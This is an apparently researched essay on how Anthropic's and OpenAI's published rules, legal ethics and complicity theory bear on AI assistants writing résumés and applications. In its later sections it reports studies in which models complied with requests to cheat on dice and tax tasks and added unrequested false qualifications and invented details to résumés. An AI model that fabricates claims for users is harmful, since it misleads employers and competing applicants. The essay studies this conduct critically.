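Because many people send Claude similar messages, Askell and colleagues suggest that it imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Their example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. A few of the 1,000 may mean harm, but most are curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find. Claude should say which chemicals not to mix, but be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

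The exercise works well for résumés. Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude to make a line about customer email sound stronger, and 100 of them would accept a false one. A rewrite that keeps to the facts gives the other 900 what they wanted, and Claude doesn't have to accuse anyone of dishonesty. If 1,000 people say they took two courses and want a degree on their résumé, most of them want to mislead employers. Some may be joking or writing fiction, but Claude can ask whether they are.

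The exercise also gives assistants a reason not to add small, unrequested exaggerations, since these would end up in the résumés of people who wanted accurate ones and didn't read the draft closely.

#### How Claude should say no

Anthropic worries about unhelpful refusals as well as harmful help. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to lecture people, assume bad intent without reason, refuse because of unlikely harms, or do a weaker version of a task while implying that this is its best. So Claude should not quietly leave the degree out. It could tell the shop assistant that it won't list a degree she doesn't have and offer "Completed two university courses in economics" instead.

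Claude's duty of honesty toward the user can help the employer too. Askell and colleagues want Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want. In their example, a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, and Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. An applicant would probably want to know that a false job title is easy to check, even if she asked only for better grammar.

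### When Claude deals with the employer directly

The constitution's remark about negotiation comes closest to describing the employer's situation. When Claude negotiates for a user, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but not represent that party's interests. If Claude were negotiating the shop assistant's salary with a recruiter, it could withhold the lowest offer she would accept but not invent a rival offer.

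Claude would break its honesty rules if it told a recruiter the false sentence "She led a team of three". If it wrote the same sentence in a résumé, the rules on harm would apply instead because the applicant is the one speaking, although the recruiter would be equally misled.

That division is harder to apply when Claude carries out tasks on its own. Anthropic offers a browser extension that can fill in forms for a user. If a job application asks whether an employer has ever dismissed the applicant, and Claude ticks "No" for someone who was dismissed, it is unclear whether the false answer is Claude's assertion or the applicant's. The applicant's name is on the form, which suggests that the assertion is hers. But Askell and colleagues rule out deceptive actions as well as deceptive artifacts, so Claude should not knowingly tick the false answer, whoever's assertion it is.

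### OpenAI's default and its limits

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", which is close to the view that an assistant is the user's pen. Yet OpenAI's honesty rule is broader than Anthropic's in one way, because it names third parties as well as users and developers. The assistant should not mislead any of them by default, but an explicit instruction can override this rule.

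OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Instructions from developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, outrank those from the people who use the products. Users can change many of the remaining defaults. They have to change some of these explicitly, but they can override a guideline implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

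Only an explicit instruction can lift OpenAI's default against misleading people, so "make me look impressive" should not be enough. If a shop assistant asks for a stronger résumé line, the AI should not invent a leadership role. Anthropic's stricter standard for uninstructed behaviour leads to the same result.

If an applicant writes, "Say I led the team, even though I didn't," her explicit instruction overrides the assistant's default against misleading an employer. The assistant must still refuse to help with fraud, because the ban on facilitating illicit behaviour is a root rule, which users cannot override.

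The scope of the ban depends largely on what "illicit" means. OpenAI describes root rules as mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could break the law. Claiming a false degree on an English job application could clearly do so under the Fraud Act. An exaggerated "led the team" might too, although a prosecution would be unlikely. A dating profile saying that a man loves hiking, when he hates it, probably breaks no law, so the assistant could write it if he asked outright. But "illicit" can also mean improper rather than illegal, and on that reading the ban would cover more exaggerations.

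It is also unclear whether OpenAI's default covers documents that a user sends. An assistant that emails false claims to an employer misleads the employer directly, while one that drafts a résumé does so only through a user who can read, change or discard the draft. If the default covers only what the assistant itself communicates, OpenAI's rule is much closer to Anthropic's than the words "third parties" suggest. Applying it to users' documents as well makes more sense for a rule meant to protect outsiders, since people mostly use assistants to prepare text that they send themselves.

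#### Good intentions and light editing

OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume good intent and not to overstep when editing. An applicant who lists a degree should not have to prove she earned it, and if she asks for help with commas, the assistant should leave her claims alone.

The editing rule protects employers from exaggerations that the applicant never asked for, but it means that a false job title already in her draft may stay there. In a similar example from the constitution, Askell and colleagues think that a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want substantive changes to the content. The best way to combine light editing with honesty is to fix what the applicant asked for and mention the doubtful line separately, as Claude would with other bugs in the programmer's code.

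An applicant may paste in an employer's application form that says "Do not use AI". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tells its assistant to treat that sentence as a command. OpenAI gives quoted text no authority by default. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document as information and to take account of them when deciding how to act. Claude therefore doesn't have to obey the employer's rule, but it should consider that the employer has not consented to AI help.

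#### Later versions

The rules above come from the Model Spec of October 27, 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions. The December 2025 version added principles for users under 18. The August 18, 2026 version clarified how assistants should treat teenagers and handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI's summaries mention no change to the rules on illicit behaviour or misleading third parties, though both revisions also included smaller edits.

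### Companies that build résumé tools

Many applicants use a résumé website built on one of these models, and the company behind the website, which Anthropic calls an operator, also gives the model instructions. Anthropic tells Claude to generally follow an operator's instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. "Use confident, active verbs" is an ordinary instruction, but "Add any qualification the job advertisement asks for" would produce false claims for almost everyone who used the site.

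Under OpenAI's system, the résumé company is a developer. It could explicitly override the default against misleading people, but not the ban on illicit behaviour, so it could instruct the model to exaggerate in misleading ways that aren't illicit. Its customers might not know, since users often cannot see a developer's instructions.

Both AI companies also have usage policies, which set rules for people and businesses rather than for how a model should respond. Operators must accept Anthropic's policies and take responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. Anthropic's latest update took effect on November 12, 2026. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) describes changes concerning abuse of the models, weapons software, surveillance, election targeting and AI-controlled hardware, which have little to do with job applications.

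Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft focuses on keeping humans in control of very capable AI and is meant to guide model development from 2027.

### Clear rules or good judgement

In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor Yuval Shany criticises Anthropic for relying on broad standards instead of clear rules. He also argues that if Anthropic thinks the constitution is hard for the public to read, it should have written a more accessible version. Employers have reason to agree, because to find out whether Claude should help an applicant invent a degree, they would have to combine the passage on Claude's own assertions with the passage on artifacts and then weigh a list of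 factors.

Askell and colleagues concede part of this in the constitution. They write that clear rules are more predictable and make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly. But rules also fail in situations nobody foresaw, and training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour elsewhere. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping people.

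Résumés offer some support for both rules and judgement. A rule against writing claims that Claude can't verify would make Claude useless to applicants, because it can verify almost nothing about their careers. Judgement also works better for a word like "managed", which may be fair for one applicant and false for another. But a rule against listing a qualification that the user says she doesn't have would be short, clear and hard to misapply. Anthropic may already have such a rule, since it also gives Claude more specific guidelines and doesn't publish all of them.

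The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, approves of the high standard of honesty and writes that "you have to go all the way here". Anthropic comes close to that for people who talk to Claude, but an employer who only reads what Claude helped to write has to rely on the harm rules, which offer weaker protection. An earlier review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, criticizes the examples in the February 2025 Model Spec as too easy to show where the line falls. Résumés would supply better ones. Few people need help deciding about an invented degree, but a harder case, such as "managed customer email", would show how OpenAI wants its default to work.

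OpenAI has its own reason for not making the assistant responsible for protecting people outside the conversation. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a model should not choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. This is a good reason to let an applicant choose between "answered" and "handled". It is a weaker reason to help an applicant claim a false degree, because the law already protects the employer in that case and the assistant doesn't need a view of its own.

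### Three requests under the two documents

The differences are easiest to see in three requests an applicant might make after telling the assistant the truth.

| Request | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| "Polish this true line on my résumé." | Help, without changing what it claims | Help, without changing what it claims |
| "I took two courses. Write that I have a degree." | Decline and offer a true alternative | Decline if the false claim counts as illicit |
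| "Write my application essay in the first person from these notes." | Usually help, with more doubt if the reader forbids it | Usually help, even if the reader forbids it, unless this counts as illicit |

The texts make it mostly clear that an assistant should help when a user asks it to polish a true line. Both companies want their models to help with ordinary writing and to respect the limits of an editing request. How far the assistant may go in making the line sound better has to be inferred. Askell and colleagues would hold Claude responsible for an exaggeration it added unasked, and OpenAI's default should rule out such an addition, but neither position defines exactly when a stronger verb becomes an exaggeration.

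Under Anthropic's text, the deception in a document claiming a false degree counts against helping, and Claude must weigh it against the benefits. That Claude should refuse is a strong inference, but the text does not state it directly. Under OpenAI's text, the applicant's explicit request lifts the default, but the ban on illicit behaviour still applies. Applying that ban here requires inferring that a false degree is illicit, which is easy to defend in England. In the United States, criminal charges are unlikely, but lying about a degree to get a job is hard to describe as anything but improper.

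Claude has to infer the most when asked for a first-person essay. Writing "I" on behalf of someone else does not break Claude's honesty rules, because Claude and the user both know whose voice it is. If the facts are true, only the claim that the user wrote the essay could deceive the reader, and the constitution's guidance on honesty and harm does not discuss authorship. If nothing in the conversation suggests that the reader expects unaided work, imagining 1,000 users sending the same request favours writing the essay, because some want a model to learn from and others are writing for readers who allow AI help.

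If the applicant pastes in a rule that the essay must be her own work, the two documents lead to somewhat different responses. Claude then knows that the reader doesn't consent and that an essay it wrote would be passed off as hers, so Anthropic's harm rules favour offering questions, an outline or comments on her own draft. Under the Model Spec, her explicit request lifts the default against misleading the reader, and breaking a university's rule is usually not a crime. OpenAI's assistant could therefore write the essay unless "illicit" includes breaking an institution's rules.

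When an applicant's notes lack detail, an assistant that follows either document should ask her what happened. A first-person essay needs particular moments, and notes such as "grandfather's bakery, early mornings, learned patience" contain almost none. If the assistant makes up a burnt tray of rolls and a grandfather's kind words, the essay will contain false memories that she never asked for.

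## What lawyers and résumé writers may say for a client

Lawyers and résumé writers were writing on behalf of clients long before AI assistants were. Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 4.1 covers what a lawyer tells outsiders while representing a client, and Rule 1.2(d) covers helping a client do wrong. Résumé writers have only the voluntary codes of their associations.

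### How far a lawyer may favour a client

Missouri's version of Rule 4.1 is almost identical to the ABA's. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985) bars lawyers from knowingly telling outsiders a falsehood about the law or a material fact. It also bars them from staying silent about a material fact if that would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality requires silence. Otherwise, lawyers generally don't have to tell the other side facts that would help it.

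Much depends on what counts as a statement of fact. PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* quotes an official comment on the rule, under which negotiators ordinarily don't take some statements as factual, such as estimates of what something is worth and statements about what settlement a party would accept. The ABA treats other negotiation "puffing" the same way, according to The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024).

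Suppose the shop assistant worked in the United States and had a lawyer negotiate her starting salary. The lawyer could say that she wouldn't take the job for less than $42,000, even if she would accept $38,000, and could call her an outstanding organiser. But the lawyer couldn't say that her current job pays $40,000 when it pays $34,000. That would be what the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* calls a "specific, verifiable false claim", which goes beyond acceptable posturing.

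A lawyer can also break the rule without saying anything false, because partly true but misleading statements can be misrepresentations, according to the comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Truthfulness in Statements to Others*. If the lawyer argued for a higher salary by saying "She answered customer email, and complaints fell 25 percent", the employer could reasonably object. The lawyer could usually leave out a job that ended badly. The boundary is vague. Todd, in a column for the District of Columbia's bar association, notes that neither the rule nor its comments define a material fact, and cites a study in which many respondents did not recognise an omission as a misrepresentation.

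Rule 1.2(d) matters more when the lawyer only drafts a document that the client will send. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2* bars a lawyer from helping with conduct "that the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent" but allows the lawyer to explain its legal consequences. So a lawyer could tell the shop assistant what might happen if she claimed to have been a manager, but couldn't help her make the claim if it amounted to fraud.

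Many exaggerations fall short of fraud. A more general rule, 8.4(c), forbids lawyers to act dishonestly or deceitfully, even in their private lives. But according to *RPC 8.4(b), (c)*, a guide to Washington State's rules, the state's supreme court has not settled whether a lawyer can break the rule by staying silent. The limits on lawyers are therefore clearest when they speak to the other side themselves, much as Anthropic holds Claude to stricter honesty in its own assertions than in a user's documents.

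### Court papers with a hidden author

Some people who represent themselves in court have a lawyer write their papers without telling the judge. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether this deceives the court.

In 1978 the ABA said that the court and the other side had to know that a lawyer had helped a self-represented person, though not which lawyer. New York City's bar association took a similar view in 1987 and proposed marking ghostwritten papers "Prepared by Counsel". New York Legal Ethics' *Ethics of Ghost Lawyering* explains that judges read the papers of self-represented people more generously. A person with a hidden lawyer gets this leniency without needing it, to the disadvantage of the court and the other side. In 1998 a federal court in California called a lawyer's ghostwriting "unprofessional conduct", but did not hold the lawyer in contempt because the rules were unclear.

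The American Bar Association (ABA) reversed its earlier position in *Formal Opinion 07-446* (2007). It concluded that a lawyer's help has no bearing on the merits of a case, so a litigant doesn't have to disclose it unless a law or court rule requires it. The ABA also doubted that hidden help brings unfair leniency, because a judge will notice good work and poor work gives the litigant no advantage. The lawyer isn't being dishonest either, because a lawyer who doesn't sign the papers is "making no statement at all to the forum". The lawyer would be dishonest if the client said that no lawyer helped and that statement could be attributed to the lawyer.

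This reasoning supports undisclosed AI help when authorship doesn't affect the reader's decision, as when an employer is hiring a lorry driver. It is weaker when the employer treats the letter as a sample of the applicant's writing, because who wrote it then matters to the decision. An employer is also less able than a judge to correct for hidden help, since a clear letter no longer shows who wrote it. The ABA's permission doesn't cover cases where the reader has a rule against such help.

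People now use AI for some of this ghostwriting. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18 percent of filings by self-represented people. Courts have mostly punished the person who files the papers. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that U.S. courts had ordered at least 24 self-represented people to pay sanctions.

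The insurer Nippon Life is also trying to hold OpenAI responsible for a user's court filings. According to its complaint, Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. She gave ChatGPT her correspondence with the lawyer, dismissed her lawyers and went back to court with ChatGPT's help. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* reports that she filed 21 motions, and that Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence and of aiding her abuse of the court process. The case was still pending in October 2026. The licensing claim would have little relevance to résumés, which anyone may write. The claim about aiding her is closer to one an employer might bring over a résumé, because Nippon is a third party that says it was harmed by documents an assistant drafted for someone else.

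### What résumé writers promise

The résumé writers' association PARWCC has the more demanding of two American codes. Its *Code of Ethics* (2025) tells members "Do not fabricate or conceal facts". Members should also coach clients to present accurate achievements backed by evidence, and should explain the risks of misrepresentation to them. The ban on concealing facts makes more sense as a ban on hiding something in order to mislead, since every résumé leaves things out and a literal reading would rule out ordinary framing.

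PARWCC's code requires members who use AI for a substantial part of the work to have a person review the result for accuracy. They must also disclose AI use and get consent before submitting a client's data. These rules seem to protect the client, and the code does not mention telling employers.

The National Résumé Writers' Association (NRWA) asks for less. Its *Code of Ethics* has nine duties, including accurate advertising of a member's own services, but none covers the accuracy of a client's résumé. A duty to comply with the law would presumably rule out helping with fraud. The NCDA's *Code of Ethics* (2024), written for career counsellors and similar professionals, includes truthfulness towards people with whom they "come into contact", which may not cover an employer who only reads a client's résumé.

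None of these duties clearly requires a writer to check a client's history. A résumé writer on the jobs site WayUp says accuracy is a shared duty: the client supplies true information and the writer represents it correctly, but the writer doesn't have to verify it. This division of work is sensible as long as writers don't use it as an excuse to include claims the client has admitted are false.

### Whether the writer is only a pen

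The argument for holding only the applicant responsible for the text is that she knows what happened, decides what to send and puts her name on it. She could also have typed a false job title without help. The ABA's position on ghostwriting partly supports this view, since it treats the papers as the litigant's statement. But the ABA allows ghostwriting only if the lawyer follows the other rules, including the ban on assisting fraud, so a lawyer whose name isn't on a document can still be responsible for helping to write it.

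The opposing view is that someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong shares the blame for it. The doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin develop this idea in a book, which they summarise in *On complicity and compromise* (2017). People who commit a wrong together each bear full responsibility. Complicity is a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits, and it comes in degrees. A résumé writer who types a client's lie is normally complicit, but one who plans the lie with the client may be a full partner in it.

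*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) sets out Lepora and Goodin's minimum conditions for complicity. The helper's contribution must be voluntary and not accidental. The helper must also know, or be to blame for not knowing, that they are contributing and that what they are contributing to is wrong. They don't have to want the wrong to succeed.

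The philosopher Christopher Kutz also requires an intention to take part in a joint action, so a writer who wanted only the fee might not be complicit. Lepora and Goodin reply in their 2013 book that people can contribute to a project without joining it, as a donor to a Boy Scout troop does. If you hand Sam a match knowing that he will use it to kill someone, you have helped with the killing even if you only wanted to give him a match. This seems right for résumé writers too. Their help with a lie is just as useful when they are indifferent to the employer, though their indifference may make the lie less malicious.

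Lepora and Goodin also offer a formula for blame, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out in full. In words, it is:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A helper's responsibility depends on how freely they act and how much they know. Their contribution depends on factors such as how essential the help is and how close it comes to the final act. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a false job title has a badness of 10 and the writer's contribution is only 0.2 because the client could easily type the title herself.

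| The writer | Responsibility | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the title is false and only wants the fee | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Knows it is false and hopes the employer believes it | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspects it is false and avoids asking | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Has no reason to doubt it and no way to check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

#### A writer who knows

A writer contributes less to a lie the client could have written herself, but still contributes something and bears some blame. That need not settle whether helping was wrong overall. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of their book, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews from murder. A résumé writer will rarely have that kind of reason to invent a manager's title.

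#### A writer who suspects

Half responsibility may be too lenient for a writer who avoids asking. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020), which covers work outside litigation, treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If the facts a lawyer already has make it highly probable that the client wants help with a crime or fraud, the lawyer must ask more questions. If the client won't answer them, the lawyer must ordinarily decline the work or withdraw.

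In one of the ABA's examples, a woman asked a lawyer to prepare a document giving her sole power over her wealthy grandfather's affairs. The lawyer had not consulted the grandfather, and a paralegal had seen that his condition was deteriorating. The granddaughter might have been honest, but the Indiana State Bar Association's ethics committee concluded that the lawyer had to find out whether she was before drafting anything. In a money-laundering case, Oregon's supreme court disbarred a lawyer who said he had been "an unwitting dupe to a talented con man".

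The ABA does not equate carelessness with knowledge, though other professional duties may still require a lawyer who has only a vague doubt to ask. People can be to blame even without proof that they are doing wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports a plausible argument that people who believe they are doing wrong can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know it.

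Suppose the shop assistant gives a writer an old résumé that calls her a shop assistant and a new draft that calls her Customer Service Manager for the same period. The writer should ask which title is right. She may have been promoted, in which case she can answer in a few seconds. If she tells a believable lie, most of the responsibility moves back to her.

#### A writer who cannot check

The ABA says clients are "generally entitled to be believed rather than doubted", partly because investigations can be slow and expensive. It cites a 2014 Iowa case in which a longstanding client deceived his lawyer about a fraudulent property transfer. The court declined to infer that the lawyer knew of the fraud, even though disciplinary counsel called the circumstances highly suspicious.

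The pen view is most convincing here. If the shop assistant says she was a manager and nothing suggests otherwise, a writer who puts that title on her résumé has done nothing wrong, and the client alone is to blame for the lie. This reasoning doesn't cover a title the writer made up, because even a writer who can't check the client's past can know which claims came from the client.

### Where an assistant differs from a human writer

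A lawyer who helps with fraud can lose the right to practise. PARWCC can only expel a member, who may go on writing résumés. An AI assistant has no licence or membership to lose, though penalties can still influence the company that trains and sells it, which is one reason the Nippon case matters. A professional code works partly because the writer fears the consequences, but the company has to build restraint into an assistant beforehand.

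An assistant also rarely sees evidence and has to work mostly from what the user tells it. Lawyers can ask for contracts and bank records, and the New Jersey Supreme Court once said that a lawyer asked to draft suspicious property agreements had a duty to learn all the details of the deal. An assistant can still notice contradictions and ask about them, and it may notice more if it has access to the user's old résumés or email.

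Neither profession offers much support for warning readers without the user's knowledge. Lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side, and confidentiality can forbid it even when a client is planning fraud. An assistant can decline to write a false job title without warning the employer.

An assistant may write for dozens of people applying for the same job, and this difference weakens the analogy more than any other. A law firm generally can't represent clients with directly conflicting interests unless they consent, but applicants don't know which of their rivals use the same assistant. Lepora and Goodin argue that the weight of a contribution depends partly on its frequency, so a small exaggeration matters more when an assistant repeats it for everyone who asks. A lawyer who bends the facts can at least say that the other side has a lawyer too. An assistant that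 invents a manager's title for one applicant may be taking the job from another applicant it helped, who asked it to keep to the truth.

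## What assistants do when a false claim would help the user

People sometimes refuse to cheat for someone else even when cheating is profitable, but language models may not refuse unless their developers train them to. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how readily people ask a machine to cheat for them and how readily it complies. The experiments used tasks involving dice and taxes rather than résumés.

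### Cheating at dice

In the die-roll task, participants saw die rolls on a screen, reported each number and earned one US cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a 6 earned 60.

In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

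| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose a set of past reports for the machine to learn from: honest, somewhat inflated or always 6 | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

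A second study let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty under each method was almost the same as in the first study.

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write something like "if I roll a 2, report a 6". With the dial, the participant can ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. Köbis and colleagues think this deniability makes cheating feel less dishonest. The 15 percent figure needs care, though, because it counts as honest only the participants who turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat.

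An applicant who types "make this sound more impressive" also sets a goal without saying how to reach it. Unlike the dice players, she can read the draft before anyone relies on it, but she can choose not to read it closely.

### How often models and people obeyed

In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a machine. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and machines got no more such requests than humans. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, with a financial reward for following the instructions.

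When told to cheat fully, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. About half of the human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money.

Köbis and colleagues then added warnings. One was a general reminder that "dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity". Another was that misreporting a roll was dishonest. The strictest was a ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers placed each warning either in the system message, where a developer sets rules for the whole conversation, or at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating whatever the warning, but the other three mostly continued unless the ban came at the end of the user's instructions.

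A follow-up study used a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross and kept the rest. The models followed roughly 60 percent of the instructions to declare nothing, compared with about 95 percent of the worst instructions in the dice task. Köbis and colleagues suggest that tax evasion may have made the models more cautious because it breaks a well-known rule. People, including the 869 who served as agents in the tax task, followed only about 25 to 40 percent of such instructions across the two tasks. As in the dice task, the ban worked best at the end of the user's instructions.

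The results suggest that in 2023 and 2024, widely used models would usually state a plain falsehood when a user asked for one, and that a general reminder to be honest did little to stop most of them. Current models may behave differently. If the tax result carries over to résumés, a model would be more likely to refuse to write an invented degree than "managed customer email", since everyone knows that inventing a degree is wrong.

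But a résumé gives a model many more ways to deceive than a die roll does, because a word like "managed" may be partly true, while a reported 6 is either true or false. The dice players also had to ask for dishonesty in some way, whereas an applicant may ask only for better prose. Köbis and colleagues mention a closer parallel, in which regulators penalised the maker of a tool that turned users' vague guidance into product reviews with specific, false details.

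### Claims that nobody asked for

Early users of ChatGPT got very different results. When Fortune (2023) asked it to write a résumé, it first requested the user's work history, education and skills. UC San Diego (2023) gave it very brief prompts, and it invented jobs, degrees, certifications and references. Those inventions were easy to spot because hardly anything in the documents was true, but two false lines added to a real work history are much easier to miss.

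Few studies have tested this directly. The most informative is *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026), in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote ten invented résumés to suit job advertisements. Each candidate met most of the requirements in one advertisement and fewer than half in another. Every advertisement also contained a trap, a plausible requirement that the candidate didn't meet.

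The ordinary instructions neither encouraged nor forbade invention. A stricter version banned unsupported additions, inflated wording and attempts to cover up gaps. For a third group, Takano corrected the drafts by hand against a list of true facts. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared every résumé with those facts. Each group had 60 résumés, and a newer model, Claude Fable 5, wrote another 20.

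| Model and method | Résumés with at least one unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary instructions | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, strict instructions | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary instructions, then human correction | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Claude Fable 5, ordinary instructions | 90.0% | 4.65 |

These percentages count one small exaggeration the same as an invented certificate, so the number of claims per résumé is more informative. More than half of the problems under ordinary instructions were new claims with no basis in the original. Others were altered roles and figures, or missing qualifiers such as "basic" and "prototype". Takano had left names off the résumés for privacy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up a name and contact details in six of the 60. Gemini's verdicts were right for 18 of the 20 résumés that Takano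 checked by hand, and in the disputed cases it was hard to say whether a phrase went too far.

Nobody had asked for any of these claims, so Claude fell well short of Anthropic's stricter standard for what it does unasked.

The traps show that some inventions fill gaps in a candidate's qualifications. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the missing qualification about 47 percent of the time. It was most likely to do so when the claim was close to the candidate's real experience, as when it described marketing work as "employer-branding strategy". Human applicants can be just as willing to claim qualifications they lack, as the Port Authority's advertisement for a made-up connector showed. Strict instructions reduced the rate to about 5 percent, and human correction reduced it to about 2 percent. Without strict instructions or human correction, Claude Fable 5 added the missing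 qualification in two of 19 traps. That suggests progress on this kind of error, although Fable 5 still added unsupported claims to 18 of its 20 résumés.

Assistants may be more likely to misstate the experience of people who have worked in two fields. Takano included four such résumés, and the further apart the fields were, the more often Claude changed the person's role or the scope of their work. It described a German lawyer's legal practice as leading localization programmes, which adapt products for other countries. Takano tested only one résumé at each distance, so this pattern is tentative.

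Honest rewriting lowered quality only slightly. Gemini scored the résumés for how well they matched the job, and the average fell from 4.88 out of 5 under ordinary instructions to 4.55 under strict ones. But résumés with more false claims scored higher, partly because the false claims matched the requirements in the job advertisements. An applicant who picks a tool by its match score could therefore choose the one that makes up the most claims.

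#### Smaller models and simpler checks

*Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) tested three small models on 25 invented résumés from 14 industries. The job advertisements were meant to invite false claims, for example by asking for experience with several rival cloud services. Without safeguards, GPT-4.1-nano averaged 2.48 detected errors per résumé, Llama-3.1-8B 4.44 and GPT-4o-mini 5.36.

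Most of the errors were cloud services that the person had never mentioned using. All three models added cloud skills to the résumé of a software intern with three months' experience and no cloud work. GPT-4.1-nano wrote that a bank analyst had used "vector databases for semantic search" between 2017 and 2019, years before the technique became common. An employer who knows the field would notice the dates and might reasonably conclude that the applicant had lied.

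Indukuri and Agrawal then told GPT-4.1-nano not to invent or change facts. With the model's randomness at its lowest setting, their software found no errors. But it searched for a narrower set of errors than Takano did, such as technologies from the wrong period, cloud services missing from the original, and changed employers or job titles. A résumé could pass those checks and still falsely claim that someone had cut costs by a fifth, so the result isn't directly comparable with Takano's 50 percent.

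Indukuri and Agrawal also tried adding automatic safeguards to the instructions. The few remaining errors included changes of "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst", which they call probable false alarms. An employer might disagree, because "lead" can mean that the analyst directed other people's work. One safeguard also used the same code as the error count, so the very low error totals with all safeguards on partly reflect how the test was built.

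Rewriting doesn't have to add facts. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), researchers made five versions of each of 102 candidate profiles, including one polished for tone without any new skills. An automatic check passed 505 of the 510 résumés, so at least 97 of the 102 polished ones passed. The check followed fixed rules, so it could easily have missed a change from "helped" to "led".

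Models may also use style to compensate for a weak candidate. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write 5,500 cover letters. Almost all used more complicated language for candidates who fitted the job less well. Elaborate language can make thin experience harder to see, even though it isn't false.

Researchers set the rewriting tasks in all these tests, and no applicant openly asked for a lie. People did ask for lies in the dice and tax experiments, but those did not involve résumés. There is therefore still little data on how often current assistants refuse to add a degree that the user admits she never earned.

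#### What adherence scores leave out

Broader tests of whether models follow their developers' published rules don't settle the question either. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave OpenAI's models 596 prompts based on the company's Model Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. Compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for misleading third parties and left out tasks in which a model acts on its own.

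*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules, then an earlier constitution, on 84 percent of the prompts based on them, while Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's on 64 percent. These averages cover dozens of rules on topics from political opinions to the style of refusals, so a model could score well and still embellish most of the résumés it writes.

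### Tying each line to evidence

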